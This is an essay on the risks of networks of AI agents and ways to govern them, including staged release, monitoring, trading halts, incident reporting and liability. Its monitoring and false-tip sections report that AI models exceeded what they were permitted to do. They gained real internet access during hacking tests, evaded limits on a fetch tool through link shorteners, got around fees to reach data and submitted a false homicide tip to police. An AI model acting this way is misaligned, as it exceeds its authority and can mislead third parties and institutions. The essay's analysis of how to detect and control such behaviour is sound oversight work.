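Simulations have an uneven record with AI agents. Baumann and Starnini forecast the average size of cascades very well, but in the same artificial setting where they had measured the agents. Showing that a simulation matches a deployment is much harder. Hammond and colleagues want researchers to study this match directly, and warn that simulators have to trade accuracy against cost. They also recommend deliberately including rare, high-stakes situations, since a faithful simulation of ordinary days will seldom produce one. A simulation can still contain only the situations and interactions that its designers thought to include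 or allowed to develop. It would be most convincing if its designers published a forecast before release and then compared it with what happened.

### Gradual release

Releasing a system to a few users first makes up for some of the limits of simulated testing, because the system runs among real people in real surroundings. It also limits the damage from problems nobody foresaw. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at about the same time, and some 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The fault was an ordinary bug that a small first stage would very probably have exposed. The company then adopted staged releases for updates of that kind.

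Thresholds are harder to detect through a staged release. Suppose that agents connect at random and will have an average of two connections each after full release. This average grows in proportion to the number of agents, so releasing the system to 10%, 25% and then 50% of users gives averages of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. In a random network, the largest cluster contains a negligible share of the agents until the average exceeds one. It would therefore remain negligible through all three stages, then contain about 80% of the agents at full release. A developer who watched only for outbreaks of errors would have no warning of this change. Counting connections would show the threshold approaching, at least if the real network resembled the random one.

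A staged release can also create combinations that nobody tested. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on its eight order-routing servers over several days, and a technician missed one. According to a US Securities and Exchange Commission order, the old code on that server processed the new instructions incorrectly and sent millions of orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. When AI agents are released in stages, old and new versions run together at each stage, so each mixture needs testing too.

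### Monitoring populations of agents

Monitoring helps because people can often forecast a group's outcome better after seeing some of its history, as with the Pólya urn. It is most useful early, when a small correction can still change the outcome.

Monitoring a multi-agent system requires choosing what to measure. Bisconti and colleagues suggest measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents and what share of agents adopt a risky behaviour, but they did not test these measures. Measures of synergy are another option, but they miss simple herding. Hammond and colleagues recommend identifiers for agents, so that observers can tell which agents are interacting, and "ecosystem graphs", which record which products depend on which models. These would at least show when thousands of apparently separate agents rely on the same model and may therefore fail together.

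Using several AI monitors helps less if they share blind spots. If three monitors each miss 10% of incidents independently, only 0.1% of incidents get past all three. If the monitors are copies of one model, they may all miss the same 10%. Bisconti and colleagues recommend using different kinds of monitor for this reason.

Rare events are difficult to find even in complete records, as Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during hacking tests. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth incident.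 The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which were flagged in a first pass for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Anthropic notes that each of those incidents involved a single instance of Claude. Group failures could be harder to find. When nine agents crowd onto one resource, each agent's transcript looks reasonable, so a monitor that reads transcripts one by one will find nothing to flag.

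### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A milder case went unnoticed for more than two months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

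The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. Rushby describes this kind of missing requirement, and here it was exposed by a single model using a website.

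Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7, by their account. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, but they had not noticed the tip either. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they looked for it only after Anthropic contacted them, and found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter therefore did more to prevent harm in this case than any measure aimed at AI.

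Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also said it was changing its training and moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. In the company's tests, new tools blocked every reported case. Blocking known cases is a reasonable minimum, but the tools were built after those cases were known, so the result gives little evidence about the next unexpected behaviour. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight group Transluce welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification, since outsiders had learned of the incident only because Anthropic chose to report it.

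### Limits on connection and speed

Disconnecting a system is the simplest way to stop it from affecting others. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. This makes the tests less realistic, because testers cannot observe how a model would behave with access.

Deployed agents need some connections, but limiting the number and kind can keep a network below the threshold at which errors spread widely. Hammond and colleagues suggest capping the number of agents that interact, or charging for access when a system is crowded, as some cities charge drivers. They also suggest controlling whether developers update their models at the same time. Routers are an encouraging precedent, since adding randomness to their timing prevents them from synchronising.

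Experiments with AI agents give less support for cutting communication in general. Without messages, Paliskara and colleagues' Opus 5 teams did far worse at sharing a computing budget but better at booking patients, so a single rule on messaging for both tasks would have worsened results on one of them.

Speed limits give people more time to respond to feedback between agents. An error that doubles with each round of messages grows about a million-fold in 20 rounds. If a round takes a second, people have 20 seconds to notice and react, but a rule requiring a minute between rounds gives them 20 minutes. The limit does not weaken the feedback, so it is useful only if someone is watching and knows what to do. It also delays the agents' useful work, which gives their owners a reason to avoid it. If only some agents obey, the fastest ones may gain while the others lose.

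### Automatic halts and the evidence from stock markets

When people cannot react in time, software can stop the system. Hammond and colleagues propose enforced pauses when agents' behaviour passes a set threshold, or a return to the agents' earlier strategies. They point to financial markets as a model. Markets have used such pauses, called circuit breakers, for decades, so there is evidence about how well they work.

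US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the Dow Jones index fell almost 23% on October 19, 1987. Under the current rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Exchanges also pause trading in individual stocks whose prices move too far too fast.

The flash crash is one of the best arguments for halts, because the E-mini stopped falling after a trading pause of only five seconds. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the market-wide rule stopped trading on four days, and the index did not go on to reach the 13% limit on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. But its members had designed or used the system, and nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts.

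China's experience was much worse. From January 4, 2016, a 5% fall in its main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On January 4 and 7, the index hit the first limit, then hit the second within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the scheme after four days of trading. One likely reason for the failure is the "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being locked in rush to sell before a halt and so help to cause it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a halt can make prices more volatile near the limit and more likely to reach it. The Chinese limits left little room for recovery after the first halt because they were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American limits.

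Studies of halts in single shares have also had mixed results. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and NYSE Trading Halts*, compared the first full day of trading after a halt with similar periods without one. Volatility was 50% to 115% higher after the halts. The exchange often called halts because of important news, which may account for part of the difference. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied the automatic pauses that US exchanges introduced after the flash crash. The pauses interrupted runs of falling or rising prices and helped traders find a new price, but volatility rose afterwards.

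Halts can also interfere with one another. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Each pause followed a rule that was sensible for a single share, but traders value a fund by the prices of the shares it holds, so pauses in the shares made the funds harder to price. Pauses in the funds also stopped traders from correcting the funds' prices.

The evidence supports halts as a way to interrupt fast feedback and give people time to act. It does not show that halts calm a system down, and it suggests that design details can determine whether they help or harm. Halting AI agents raises further problems. Most groups of agents have no single number, like a market price, that everyone can watch for signs of trouble. Agents that learn about a halt may hurry to finish before it, as traders do. Stopping agents halfway through moving money or patients' appointments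 may itself be dangerous. Nobody can stop all the agents on the internet the way an exchange can stop everyone who trades on it.

AI systems are easier to halt inside one company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it, or unexpectedly gain internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a test does little harm, so many false alarms are acceptable. The software might well have missed the false tip, which came from a model whose task already involved using real websites.

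### Incident reporting and the law

If people often discover emergent behaviour only by seeing it, developers benefit from reports of what others have seen. Once one developer reports a behaviour, every other developer can test for it. Developers can also report behaviour before they understand it, as Mogul's team did with unfair Ethernet traffic. Reports help least with behaviour that never takes the same form twice, and they cannot include behaviour that nobody has detected.

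The European Union's main guidance for the largest models is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider when they look for serious risks. It also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, and names simulation as one possible method. But it assigns these duties to the provider of each model and does not prescribe a test of several companies' systems together.

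Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The false tip was probably too minor to count under either. Both deadlines also start only once the developer knows of the incident. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before the police were notified, so a deadline could have saved at most nine days. To shorten the first 72, a law would have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

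US rules and proposals also tend to treat models one at a time. The California law defines a catastrophic risk by what "a frontier model" contributes to a single incident. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. The bill's definition of losing control covers a system that departs from its instructions or exceeds its authority, so it would not cover four driverless cars that block a crossroads while obeying their instructions.

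### When no component was at fault

Suppose those four cars delay an ambulance and the patient dies. Each car followed its rule, and each manufacturer tested its car properly. Hammond and colleagues identify two legal problems in such cases. First, courts often hold people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected the harm, perhaps neither is liable. Second, even if several parties are liable, a court has to divide the responsibility among them.

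Joint and several liability is already a good legal answer to the second problem. The victim can recover the full amount from any one of the liable parties, which can then seek contributions from the others. As long as at least one party is liable, the victim does not have to work out which agent or step was decisive, something even experts often disagree about.

The first problem becomes smaller as knowledge spreads. The first company whose cars deadlock may have a good defence, but once engineers have published the case, a company that sells cars with the same rule and no way to break a tie does not have one. It is enough that a careful manufacturer would know that such deadlocks happen, even if nobody can predict which crossroads will jam or when. Incident reports therefore affect liability as well as engineering, which may discourage companies from writing them.

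Another approach is strict liability, which makes someone pay for a harm whether or not they were careless. Yampolskiy quotes the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, who worries that unpredictable AI will let its users impose costs on others. Strict liability would limit this because users could not escape paying by showing that the harm was unforeseeable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, partly adopts this approach. It covers software and requires courts to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the one in question. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, it makes them jointly and severally liable. But the victim must still show that a product was defective, and the directive covers injury and damage to property or data, not purely financial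 losses such as those in a market crash.

Holding every developer strictly liable for any harm its agents are involved in would punish some that could not have prevented the harm, and could keep small companies out of the market. It makes more sense to put responsibility on whoever can see the whole system and change its rules. A stock exchange can do this in a market, and the safety lead could do it in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams. A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents could be responsible for testing them together, watching the traffic and stopping it when necessary. Agents that meet on the open internet have no such operator, so a legislature would have to create the role or accept that nobody will be held responsible for some harms.
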